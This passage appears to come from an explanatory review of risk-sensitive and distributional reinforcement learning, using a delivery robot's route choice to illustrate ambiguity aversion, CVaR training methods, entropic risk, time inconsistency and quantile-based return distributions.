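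The caution also depends on what the training rewards. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) studies transformers, another type of neural network, which learn to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. A network that did this perfectly would give each action a probability equal to its chance of being best. On the mixture of sound and faulty roads, it would start with the short route half the time. It would do the same if the penalty for a crash were a hundred times larger, because an action's chance of being best does not depend on how bad a mistake would be.

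### Neutral to risk and to ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent is cautious only to the extent that caution raises its average return. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) describe two resulting limits. The agent is neutral to risk and also to ambiguity, their term for uncertainty in unfamiliar situations where nobody can work out the probabilities. It assigns probabilities anyway and treats them as known.

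Their example is a choice between two transparent boxes of ten marbles. The agent picks a box and receives a payoff for one marble drawn at random from it: −1 for red, 0 for white and +1 for green. Blue marbles have an unknown payoff. There are four cases:

- In case a, the left box averages −0.4 and the right one +0.4, with the same variance.
- In case b, the left box always pays 0, while the right one holds five red and five green marbles.
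- In case c, the left box is the same as in b, but every marble on the right is blue.
- In case d, the agent has learned the payoffs of four of those blue marbles, which average 0.

| Agent | Case a | Case b | Case c | Case d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Right | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Risk-averse | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Ambiguity-averse | Right | Indifferent | Left | Left |

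The first two agents assume that each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or +1. Without this kind of assumption, they could not value the right-hand box in cases c and d. The ambiguity-averse agent considers several priors and values each box at its lowest expected payoff under any of them. It accepts the known gamble in case b but refuses the unknown ones.

A defender of Bayes-optimality can reply that a single pessimistic prior, under which most blue marbles pay −1, would produce the same choices. Grau-Moya and colleagues answer with experiments associated with the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Someone who avoids an urn of unknown contents because they expect too many losing red marbles should prefer that urn once red becomes the winning colour. People tend to avoid it in both cases, which no single prior can explain. This evidence about people does not settle how a machine should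 choose. Some economists consider ambiguity aversion irrational, while others think acting confidently on an invented probability is no more rational.

### Changing the experience

Grau-Moya and colleagues made agents sensitive to risk by changing what happens to them in training. The reward and the learning algorithm stay the same, but the simulator now responds to the agent's expectations:

1. After the agent acts, the simulator draws several possible next states using the ordinary probabilities.
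2. The agent's current value function gives each of these states a value V.
3. The simulator picks one of them at random, with weights proportional to e^(βV), where the designer chooses β.
4. The agent learns from the selected state in the usual way.

A β of zero leaves the environment unchanged, and a negative β makes bad outcomes more common than they really are. For small β, the average the agent learns is approximately the true mean plus β times the variance.

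With β at −0.01, for example, the delivery robot would crash on 8.75% of its training trips on the short route instead of 5%. Its average would be 4.75, below the long route's 6, so it would take the long route. The approximation gives 7 − 0.01 × 171, or about 5.3, and leads to the same choice. The robot still compares only averages, but it learned them in training where crashes were more common than in reality.

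The main test gave agents a choice between a box of white marbles, which always paid 0, and a box with one of 66 mixtures of red, white and green marbles. With β at −1, agents chose the white box most of the time. As β increased, they chose the mixture more often, especially when its payoffs varied widely. With β at zero, they were nearly risk-neutral. The effect of β was similar when agents could not see into the boxes and had to learn their contents over 20 draws.

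These agents have no variance term in their decision rule, so agents can learn caution from experience alone. But the designer must still choose β, which serves the same purpose as a weight on the variance. The method also needs a simulator that can try several outcomes of one action and keep the worse ones, which is impossible on a real street. The robot's values now reflect a crash rate of 8.75%, so they would mislead an engineer who used them as forecasts.

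To study ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble of twenty agents, each separately, on boxes of red, white and green marbles. The agents gave similar values to familiar boxes but disagreed about boxes with colours they had not seen. A second policy received only the average and spread of these values, and it trained on boxes that could also contain blue marbles. When blue marbles had a negative payoff, this policy learned to avoid boxes on which the agents disagreed. It then also avoided yellow marbles, which were new to both the policy and the ensemble. When blue marbles had a positive payoff, it sought out yellow ones.

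A similar system had to collect marbles scattered around a grid. After bad experiences with unfamiliar marbles in training, it picked up fewer marbles of a new colour, and also slightly fewer of the valuable green ones. These agents learned from experience how to respond to uncertainty, but they relied on the ensemble to estimate it, so the second experiment gives less support than the first to the idea that agents can do without such estimates. Grau-Moya and colleagues also warn against letting the second policy see the marbles directly. The policy might learn to react to the colour blue and ignore the ensemble, and would then fail when yellow marbles appeared.

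### Caution by accident

Agents that learn while they work can become cautious even if nobody intends it. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose the delivery robot faces the known 5% crash risk but has to learn the value of each route from its own trips. After each trip, it moves its estimate for that route a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It always takes the route with the higher estimate. Even if it starts with the correct averages of 7 and 6, its first crash lowers the short route's estimate to

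7 + 0.1 × (−50 − 7) = 1.3

The robot switches to the long route and collects no more evidence about the short one, so the estimate stays at 1.3. A run of safe trips before the crash would not have prevented this, because it could raise the estimate to 10 at most, and the crash would then lower it to 4, which is still less than 6. On average, the crash comes on the twentieth trip. From then on, an algorithm meant to maximise average reward earns one point less per trip than it could.

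If a few lucky trips make a route look better than it is, the robot keeps using it and corrects the mistake, but after bad luck it stops taking the trips that would have corrected its estimate. Giving all past trips equal weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A single crash still makes the short route look worse than the long one if it happens within the first 14 trips, which has a probability of 51%. Yael Niv and colleagues found risk aversion of this kind in simulated bees whose learning rules had evolved to collect as much nectar as possible.

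This caution is a poor substitute for designed caution because it begins only after the first crash. If the short route destroyed the robot once in 10,000 trips, most robots would never have a bad experience to learn from. The caution can also disappear when an agent explores. If the robot tries the short route on one trip in twenty regardless of its estimates, eight safe trips on that route raise its estimate from 1.3 to above 6, so after about 160 trips in total the robot may return to using the short route.

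### Too few training environments

Meta-learning works as intended only if the agent trains in enough environments to represent those it will meet. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain what goes wrong when it trains in too few, even if the new environments come from the same distribution. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better choice. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better to look through the windows.

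The map contains all the information the robot needs, but until the robot can interpret it reliably, the otters are effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw from all the environments that fit the training data, weighted by their probability given those data, and the agent is not told which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, if the prior is right, a policy's average return in this imagined problem equals its expected return in the real one after training. The best policy for the imagined problem can be quite different from the best policy in training.

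In one experiment, an agent had to identify items of clothing in images. It lost a point for each wrong guess and could guess up to 20 times per image. A standard learner trained on 10,000 images kept giving the same answer for a given image, because its first answer was always right in training, so it repeated its mistakes on new images. Suppose an agent gives one label a 90% probability and another 10%. Repeating the first label loses an average of 2 points, while switching after a wrong guess loses only 0.1. If the agent has no memory, its best policy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It then chooses the more likely label 75% of the time and loses about 0.6 points on average.

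Another of their examples produces caution in the ordinary sense. It has two equally likely environments and three actions. "Stay" always earns 0. One kind of "switch" earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Staying is not the best action in either environment, but each switch loses half a point on average, so an agent without memory should stay. An agent with memory could try one switch, see which environment it is in and then earn 1 at every later step, but this makes sense only if it can survive a first mistake.

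A policy can act correctly in almost every environment and still do worse on average than one that acts at random. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 in 99% of the possible environments and −100 in the rest. Its average reward is −0.01, so a policy that always takes it does worse than a random policy that takes it half the time.

Ghosh and colleagues turned this analysis into an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. To compute the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

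The experiments tested LEEP on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, with 200 levels for training. LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP. These results show that accounting for ignorance can raise average scores on new levels. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the games did not measure harm separately and LEEP keeps any action to which even one of its policies gives a high probability.

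### Outside the training range

Later experiments have tested agents in environments unlike those in training, where the argument for Bayes-optimality no longer applies. If a prior gives an environment a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. If the long route never flooded in training, nothing the delivery robot has learned determines whether it will turn back from a flood.

An agent can perform poorly even after a small change that should make its task easier. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the moving tiger task with sounds that were right 70% of the time, then tested them with sounds that were right 80% of the time. The agent with the predictive module averaged a return of −15.94, close to the optimum, while the reward-only agent averaged −25.56.

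An agent may still adapt if its early failures do little harm. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) trained a transformer on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through holes in the ice, and then tested it on 50 larger maps. A fall in this game only ends the attempt. The agent did worse at first than on familiar maps and improved with practice, but its success remained limited.

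Two other methods handled unfamiliar tasks better, but both used more than reward and varied training. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agent did well from the first episode, while competing methods deteriorated significantly. The paper attributes this partly to a conservative adjustment that keeps the agent from overvaluing unfamiliar states. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its agents with obstacles and goals at the edges of the map, outside the range used in training. The agents learned to behave safely there with their weights fixed, but they were also given an explicit limit on harm, and they earned more reward when the researchers raised that limit.

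## The view that risk belongs in the training objective

An agent trained to maximise average reward is cautious only where caution raises that average. Researchers who want risk in the training objective think the average is the wrong thing to maximise. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy in a self-driving car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash. Judging every plan by its worst possible outcome would be too cautious, since a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. They therefore look for a risk measure between the mean and the worst case.

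They also object to handling risk through the reward alone. Changing the penalties until the robot behaves well can become what they call "cost function hacking". Careless changes can make a robot act irrationally, as when a higher crash penalty sent the delivery robot into the canal.

To decide what makes a risk measure sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover whatever the robot ends up costing. The risk is the size of the deposit, and they argue that it should meet six conditions:

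- Monotonicity: a robot that never costs less than another never has a smaller deposit.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.
- Comonotone additivity: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up.
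- Law invariance: the deposit depends on how likely each cost is, not on which events cause it.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR all meet the six conditions. The argument assumes that money can measure every cost, so it is less useful for injuries than for repairs.

### Three ways to score a route

An agent can maximise any of these three quantities in place of the mean return E[G]:

- Variance penalty: E[G] − λ × Var[G]
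- Entropic risk: −(1/α) × log E[e^(−αG)]
- CVaR: (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ VaRₓ(G) dx

The positive numbers λ and α set how strong the risk aversion is, and τ is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. VaRₓ(G), the value at risk, is the return that separates the worst fraction x of outcomes from the rest. Entropic risk is close to the mean minus α/2 times the variance when α is small, but the exponential gives most of the weight to the lowest returns when α is large.

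Any of the three can make the delivery robot take the long route. The robot takes it if λ is above 1/171 (about 0.006), if α is above about 0.0098 or, as before, if τ is below 0.75. The three differ when the robot can also take the windfall route, which gives a reward of 6 on 95% of trips and 66 on the other 5%.

| Route | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.02 | Entropic risk, α = 0.04 | CVaR, worst 10% |
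|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 3.6 | −0.2 | −20 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Windfall | 9 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 6 |

The windfall route never returns less than the long one, but the variance penalty ranks it lower because it penalizes an unexpected gain of 60 points as much as an unexpected loss of 60. The robot therefore gives up a chance of a bonus that carries no risk of a lower return. Entropic risk and CVaR avoid this error. The exponential utility behind entropic risk always rises with the return. If one route never returns less than another, its value at risk is at least as high at every level, and so is its CVaR, which is an average of those values. CVaR still ranks the windfall and long routes equally, because the bonus lies outside the worst 10% of outcomes.

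Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, describe a correction that makes the variance penalty monotone. The agent may ignore part of its gains before computing the mean and variance, and its score is the highest it can get by choosing how much to ignore. On the windfall route, the robot gets its highest score, 6.7, by counting only about 26 of the 60 bonus points, so it now prefers this route to the long one. The short route keeps its score of 3.6, because ignoring part of its 10 points would lower the mean by more than it reduced the variance penalty.

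Cacciamani and colleagues, who work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, also point out that a risk measure on the total return does not account for when gains and losses occur. A loss in March and an equal gain in April cancel out in the total, although a bank has to finance the loss in the meantime. Their objective penalises the difference between each reward and a target for that step.

Entropic risk has a different weakness. It lacks positive homogeneity, so its score does not scale in proportion to the rewards. If the owner doubles every reward and keeps α at 0.04, the short route's score falls from −0.2 to −28.7, while its CVaR doubles from −20 to −40. A value of α that suits one scale of rewards may therefore be far too cautious or too bold on another.

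The value at risk is a poor objective by itself. The short route's value at risk at the 10% level is 10, because crashes make up only 5% of trips. A robot that maximised it would take the short route no matter how destructive a crash was. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for assessing banks' market risk.

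### Learning from the worst episodes

The most popular way to train an agent on CVaR is a policy gradient method. The policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to make some actions more likely and others less. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues published in 2015:

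1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the return R of each.
2. Estimate the value at risk q, the return that marks off the worst fraction τ of the episodes.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Compute R − q for each remaining episode. The result is zero or negative.
5. Make the actions in these episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the return fell below q.

As a formula, the change in the weights follows the direction

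(1/τN) × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where the first sum covers only the episodes that remain after step 3. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make action a more likely in state s. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update moves them the opposite way. As in the budget method, the state usually includes the reward so far.

In a batch of 400 delivery trips, half by each route, about 10 end in a crash. At the 10% level, the algorithm keeps the 40 worst trips, which are those 10 crashes and 30 of the trips by the long route, so q is 6. The crashes fall 56 points short of q and the long trips equal it, so the update makes the short route less likely. The 190 safe trips by the short route don't affect the update.

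Learning from only the worst 5% of episodes is wasteful because it discards the other 95%. The agent can also stop learning altogether. Early in training, the robot might get lost on 30% of its trips and score −60 each time, which is worse than a crash. Every trip in the worst 10% then scores −60, so the cutoff q is −60 and R − q is zero for all of them. The gradient vanishes, and the robot learns nothing from the 70% of trips on which it did better. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

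They prove that chance will rarely rescue such an agent. If a fraction b of episodes share the same lowest return and b is larger than τ, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(b − τ)²)

With 400 episodes per update, a τ of 5% and a b of 25%, the chance of an escape over a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make an escape less likely because the estimate of q varies less from batch to batch.

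Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game called the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. This path is better on average, but the long path has the higher CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes. While training on the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, so they all scored exactly −32.

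The proposed remedy, CeSoR, adds two mechanisms to the standard gradient. The first uses all episodes at the start and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training, so the agent also learns from good episodes early on, when it has most to learn. The second is a sampler that identifies which conditions produce the worst returns and generates them more often, for example by making the guard appear more frequently. The algorithm reweights these episodes to correct for the oversampling and draws 20% of each batch from the ordinary conditions.

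The agent needed both mechanisms to learn the long path. With only the sampler, it still couldn't learn from successful episodes. With only the gradual narrowing, it could, but it learned the short path because most of its training was too close to risk-neutral.

In one driving test, a car had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds, with a 0.2% chance every 1.5 seconds that the driver would brake hard. The goal was to minimise the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes (the CVaR). CeSoR reduced this cost by 28% compared with the other methods, kept a safer distance and avoided the rare accidents of the risk-neutral agent. But the standard CVaR learner scored worse on CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, which had never trained on it. Putting risk in the objective can therefore make an agent less safe if the algorithm cannot optimise that objective.

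CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which is easy to get in a simulator but harder on a real road. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) add that an agent which starts out risk-neutral may get stuck with the risk-neutral policy when the cautious one is very different. Their algorithm keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap C as C, and maximises the average of these capped returns.

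They prove that maximizing the average capped return yields the best policy for CVaR if the cap C equals that policy's value at risk. With this cap, no policy's average capped return can exceed τ times its CVaR plus (1 − τ) times C. The best policy for CVaR reaches this limit and has the highest CVaR, so any other policy with the same average capped return must also have the same CVaR. The method is closely related to giving the agent a fixed initial budget, because a capped return equals the cap minus any shortfall below it.

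The right cap for the delivery robot is 6, the value at risk of the long route. With that cap, the short route averages 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−50) = 3.2, so the robot takes the long route. With a cap of 10, the short route averages 7, and the robot takes it instead. The right cap is unknown before training, so after each batch the algorithm moves its cap part of the way towards the current policy's value at risk, but never below a chosen minimum.

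Mead and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, in which the agent keeps losing points for as long as it wanders. They trained each method six times and compared the policies it ended with:

| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

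In a betting game where each bet had an 80% chance of winning, agents trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing, while those trained with return capping learned to place bets that raised the CVaR.

The method is sensitive to the minimum cap. In the mazes, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct value gave worse results than setting it low, probably because the agent settled on the simpler short path before discovering the long one. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the researchers based the minimum on the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to learn. The proof identifies the best policy under a given cap but does not guarantee that training will find it.

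### Learning step by step with an exponential

The CVaR gradient needs the return of the whole episode before it can decide whether to use it. Entropic risk allows an agent to learn after every step. Let Q(s, a) be the entropic risk of the total undiscounted reward after taking action a in state s, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and action. Then

e^(−αQ(s, a)) = e^(−αr) × E[e^(−αQ(s′, a′))]

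An actor-critic algorithm can use this equation to train two networks together. The critic estimates Q, and the actor learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates.

Training can break down when returns are exponentiated, because the updates become either enormous or negligible. With an α of 1, a return of −100 gives an exponential of about 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large for the standard 32-bit format. A return of +100 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is almost indistinguishable from zero.

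Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, propose an algorithm called rsEAC that avoids most of these extremes:

1. The critic network outputs −αQ, the logarithm of the exponential, so it never has to produce the huge number itself.
2. For a recorded step, the algorithm compares the critic's current output x with a target y, which is −αr plus the critic's output for the next step.
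3. The training error is (eˣ − eʸ)², and its gradient contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). The algorithm takes the larger exponential out of the bracket, which leaves a number between −1 and 1. It then scales down and clips the part that could still explode.
4. The actor's weights move towards actions with a higher estimated Q. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic one in its targets, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

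Granados and Pacheco tested this critic on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings. It learned the best policy in all four, while a critic that estimated the exponential directly did so in only one. In a grid with a cliff, where one move in five went in a random direction, moderately risk-averse agents took a longer path away from the edge. But when the agent estimated the exponential directly with an α of 10, its values exploded and it never learned to reach the goal.

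Granados and Pacheco also trained three simulated robots that could run left or right, with a region of noisy rewards on one side. Over ten training runs, rsEAC mostly kept the robots out of this region. It earned more reward than an earlier exponential actor-critic on all three robots, and about as much as the best variance-based method. They acknowledge that their stabilising steps may not be enough in every setting and that someone still has to tune α for each task.

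The noise in this test averaged zero, so a robot could avoid it without giving up any reward. Mead and colleagues criticise an earlier Lunar Lander test for the same reason, since one policy could be best for both the mean and CVaR. In their own version, they added 70 points for landing on the noisy side, so avoiding the noise meant giving up those points.

*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) avoids the exponential critic with an algorithm, rsVAC, that learns two models of the environment. One predicts what the environment will do, and the other is deliberately pessimistic, reweighting outcomes by e^(−α × value). The simulator of Grau-Moya and colleagues reweighted outcomes in much the same way, but rsVAC learns both models from recorded experience. A penalty limits how far the pessimistic model can depart from the realistic one. An ordinary actor-critic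 then trains on steps that the pessimistic model simulates.

For the delivery robot with an α of 0.04, the pessimistic model raises the crash probability from 5% to 37%, which lowers the short route's average to about −12. The penalty for departing from the realistic model adds back 11.9 points. The total, −0.2, is the entropic risk in the table above, computed here as an ordinary average plus a correction.

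In one experiment, when the agent left a square through the bottom edge, it earned more the closer it was to a corner, but it lost 100 points if it left through the side. The risk-averse agent stayed near the middle. Granados and colleagues also report that rsVAC earned higher returns than three other risk-averse methods on simulated robots and learned to avoid noisy regions.

Both of its models are bell curves, which suited these tests because the noise was also bell-shaped, but they fit poorly when there is a small chance of a crash. A bell curve with the short route's mean and variance has an entropic risk of 3.6, the same as the variance-penalised score, but the route's true entropic risk is −0.2. If the model cannot represent the small chance of a disaster, the agent loses the main advantage of entropic risk over a variance penalty.

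### Plans that an agent abandons

Entropic risk allows step-by-step learning because, without discounting, applying it at every step with the same α gives the same result as applying it once to the whole return. CVaR lacks this property. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) show the consequence in a two-decision problem. One option at the start gives a reward of 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%.

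Before it starts, an agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes plans to gamble if it reaches the second choice. The worst 10% are exactly the outcomes in which it reaches that choice, so the plan has a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, compared with 0 for the safe option. If the agent recalculates when it arrives, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all −2, so it takes the 0 instead. Abandoning a plan in this way, without learning anything the plan did not allow for, is called time inconsistency.

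One solution is to keep to the original plan. This static approach applies CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode, and adjusts the level along the way. In the example, the level goes from 10% at the start to 100% at the second choice, because arriving there already puts the agent in the worst 10%. From then on, the agent maximises its average return. A static CVaR agent can therefore take more risk after bad luck, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. It can also stop being cautious after good luck, once no remaining loss could bring its total return into the worst 10%.

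The alternative is iterated risk, which applies the same measure at every step to the risk-adjusted values of the next step. The agent then has no reason to abandon its plan, but caution accumulates from step to step. Suppose one morning in ten is icy, the robot discovers the ice only after setting out, and it crashes on 5% of icy trips and on no others. The overall risk of a crash is 0.5%. Under static CVaR at the 10% level, the short route scores 0.05 × (−50) + 0.95 × 10 = 7, and the robot takes it. Under iterated CVaR, an icy trip scores −20, and because icy mornings are the worst 10%, the whole route also scores −20. The robot therefore goes the long way, as it would if every morning were icy.

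In a longer example by Gagne and Dayan, an agent with iterated CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. The iterated score is also hard to interpret. A static CVaR of −20 means that the worst 10% of trips average −20, but the robot's iterated score of −20 corresponds to its worst 1% of trips, and with more steps the fraction could be much smaller. Mead and colleagues choose static CVaR because designers can more easily interpret the risk level they set. A designer who wants the robot to be equally careful at every moment may still prefer iterated CVaR, despite the extra detours.

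### How discounting changes an agent's caution

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, combine different kinds of discounting with different degrees of risk aversion. Their agent can stop at one of six places, each further away than the last. The first pays 40 or 0 with equal probability, the second 70 or 0, the third 40 or 10, the fifth 70 or 20, and the sixth 40 or 30. The fourth pays 20 for certain. They compare exponential discounting, with a factor of 0.8 per step, with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's weight more per step at first and less per step later.

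| Aversion in the entropic risk | Best stop, exponential discounting | Best stop, hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Second | First |
| α = 0.5 | Third | Fifth |
| α = 1.5 | Fourth | Sixth |

The six combinations lead to six different choices. Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent stop sooner but makes both risk-averse agents go further. It reduces the value of the certain 20 at the fourth stop from 4.2 to 2.5 but barely changes the value of the sixth stop, so the most cautious agent continues to the end. A designer who changes the discounting to make training more stable may also change which risks the agent takes.

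Moghimi and colleagues keep such an agent consistent with its original plan by adding the time and the reward so far to its state. Under hyperbolic discounting, their consistent agent beat an inconsistent version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. This supports their treatment of time, but the comparison measured game scores, not how well the agents avoided bad outcomes.

Such an agent also becomes less risk-averse over time, because discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles. Moghimi and colleagues prove that its choices eventually become risk-neutral if the utility function is smooth, rewards are bounded and the discount weights shrink towards zero. Suppose a delivery robot has an α of 0.04, makes one trip per step and discounts by a factor of 0.9. It takes the long route only while its effective α is at least about 0.0098, and discounting reduces that α by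 10% per trip. The robot therefore takes the long route 14 times and then switches permanently to the short one, although the danger has not changed. The owner could keep it on the long route by restarting the discounting before every trip, but the robot would then depart from the plan that was best at the first trip.

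## The view that an agent should learn the whole return distribution

Each method in the previous section commits the agent to one measure of risk during training. An agent trained on CVaR at the 10% level, for example, provides no figure for the worst 1% of trips. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the whole return distribution, from which anyone can later calculate a mean, a variance or a CVaR. The idea is almost as old as Bellman's equation, but it became popular after Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, used it to build an agent that beat earlier ones on many Atari video games. That agent still chose its actions by their average return, so its success was not evidence about whether learning the distribution makes an agent more cautious.

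### From averages to distributions

The return from any moment on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Averaging both sides of this statement gives the ordinary Bellman equation. Leaving out the averaging gives the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) ≡ R + γZ(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. The sign ≡ means the two sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side is random because the reward, the next state and everything that happens afterwards are random.

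Suppose the delivery robot needs one step, with a reward of −1, to reach the short route, and its discount factor is 0.9. On one morning in ten, a closure diverts it to the long route. The equation builds the distribution at the depot from the distributions of the two routes:

1. Discounting shrinks the possible returns of 10, −50 and 6 to 9, −45 and 5.4.
2. Adding the reward of −1 shifts them to 8, −46 and 4.4.
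3. Weighting them by the chance of each route gives probabilities of 85.5%, 4.5% and 10%.

The mean of this distribution is 5.21, the same value the ordinary equation gives, but the robot now also has a record of a 4.5% chance of a return of −46.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that if a learner starts with wrong distributions and repeatedly applies the equation for a fixed policy, the distributions converge to the true ones. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form lines up the returns in two distributions from worst to best and averages the gaps between them. Each application of the equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

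When the agent is also choosing the best action, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. If a crash gave −70, for example, both routes would have a mean of 6. An agent that broke this tie differently from one update to the next would keep switching between a certain 6 and a gamble between 10 and −70. The mean at the start would stay at 6, while the CVaR at the 10% level jumped between 6 and −30. Bellemare and colleagues construct a similar case and show that a suitably consistent rule for breaking ties restores convergence. They leave open how often such instability occurs in practice.

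### Three ways to store a distribution

The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a practical algorithm has to approximate the distribution. The three best-known methods modify DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the mean return of each action.

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 possible returns and learns a probability for each. In the Atari experiments, these returns ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. After each move in a game, C51 makes the following update:

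1. It finds the action with the highest mean in the next state and takes that action's 51 probabilities.
2. It multiplies each of the 51 returns by the discount factor and adds the reward just received.
3. The results usually fall between the fixed returns, so it splits each probability between the two nearest ones. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the return 2.4 becomes 3.16. C51 then moves 90% of its probability to 3.2 and 10% to 2.8.
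4. It adjusts the network so that its prediction for the original action moves towards this new distribution.

*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) proves that methods of this type can converge when they learn from sampled experience. The splitting step preserves the mean but exaggerates the variance. C51 also counts any return outside its range as the nearest endpoint, which is a more serious problem for safety. With the Atari range, it would record a crash worth −50 as −10, and the short route would appear to have a mean of 9 instead of 7. The designer therefore has to know before training roughly how bad the worst return can be.

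Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, avoid this by doing the reverse. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. Each of its N estimates represents an equal share of the outcomes and aims at a quantile, the return below which a given fraction of outcomes lies. With 20 estimates, the levels are 2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%, the midpoints of 20 equal slices. For an estimate θ at level p, the basic update after each observed return is:

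- If the return is below θ, lower θ by k × (1 − p).
- Otherwise, raise θ by k × p.

The step size k controls how fast the agent learns. An estimate stops drifting when returns fall below it with probability p, which makes it the p-quantile. In a longer task, the agent replaces the observed return with the reward plus a discounted estimate from the next state.

Suppose the robot's 20 estimates for the short route all start at 0, and k is 1. The table shows how four of them change.

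| Level | After a safe trip (10) | After a crash (−50) | Average change per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +0.025 | −0.975 | −0.025 |
| 7.5% | +0.075 | −0.925 | +0.025 |
| 52.5% | +0.525 | −0.475 | +0.475 |
| 97.5% | +0.975 | −0.025 | +0.925 |

The lowest estimate eventually falls to −50 and the other nineteen rise to 10, so the average of all 20 is 7, the true mean. The robot learns about the crash last, because the highest estimate reaches 10 after about 11 trips, while the lowest needs about 2,000 to reach −50. A more destructive crash would not speed this up, because the update depends only on whether the return was above or below the estimate. QR-DQN's best version smooths the rule so that very small errors cause smaller changes.

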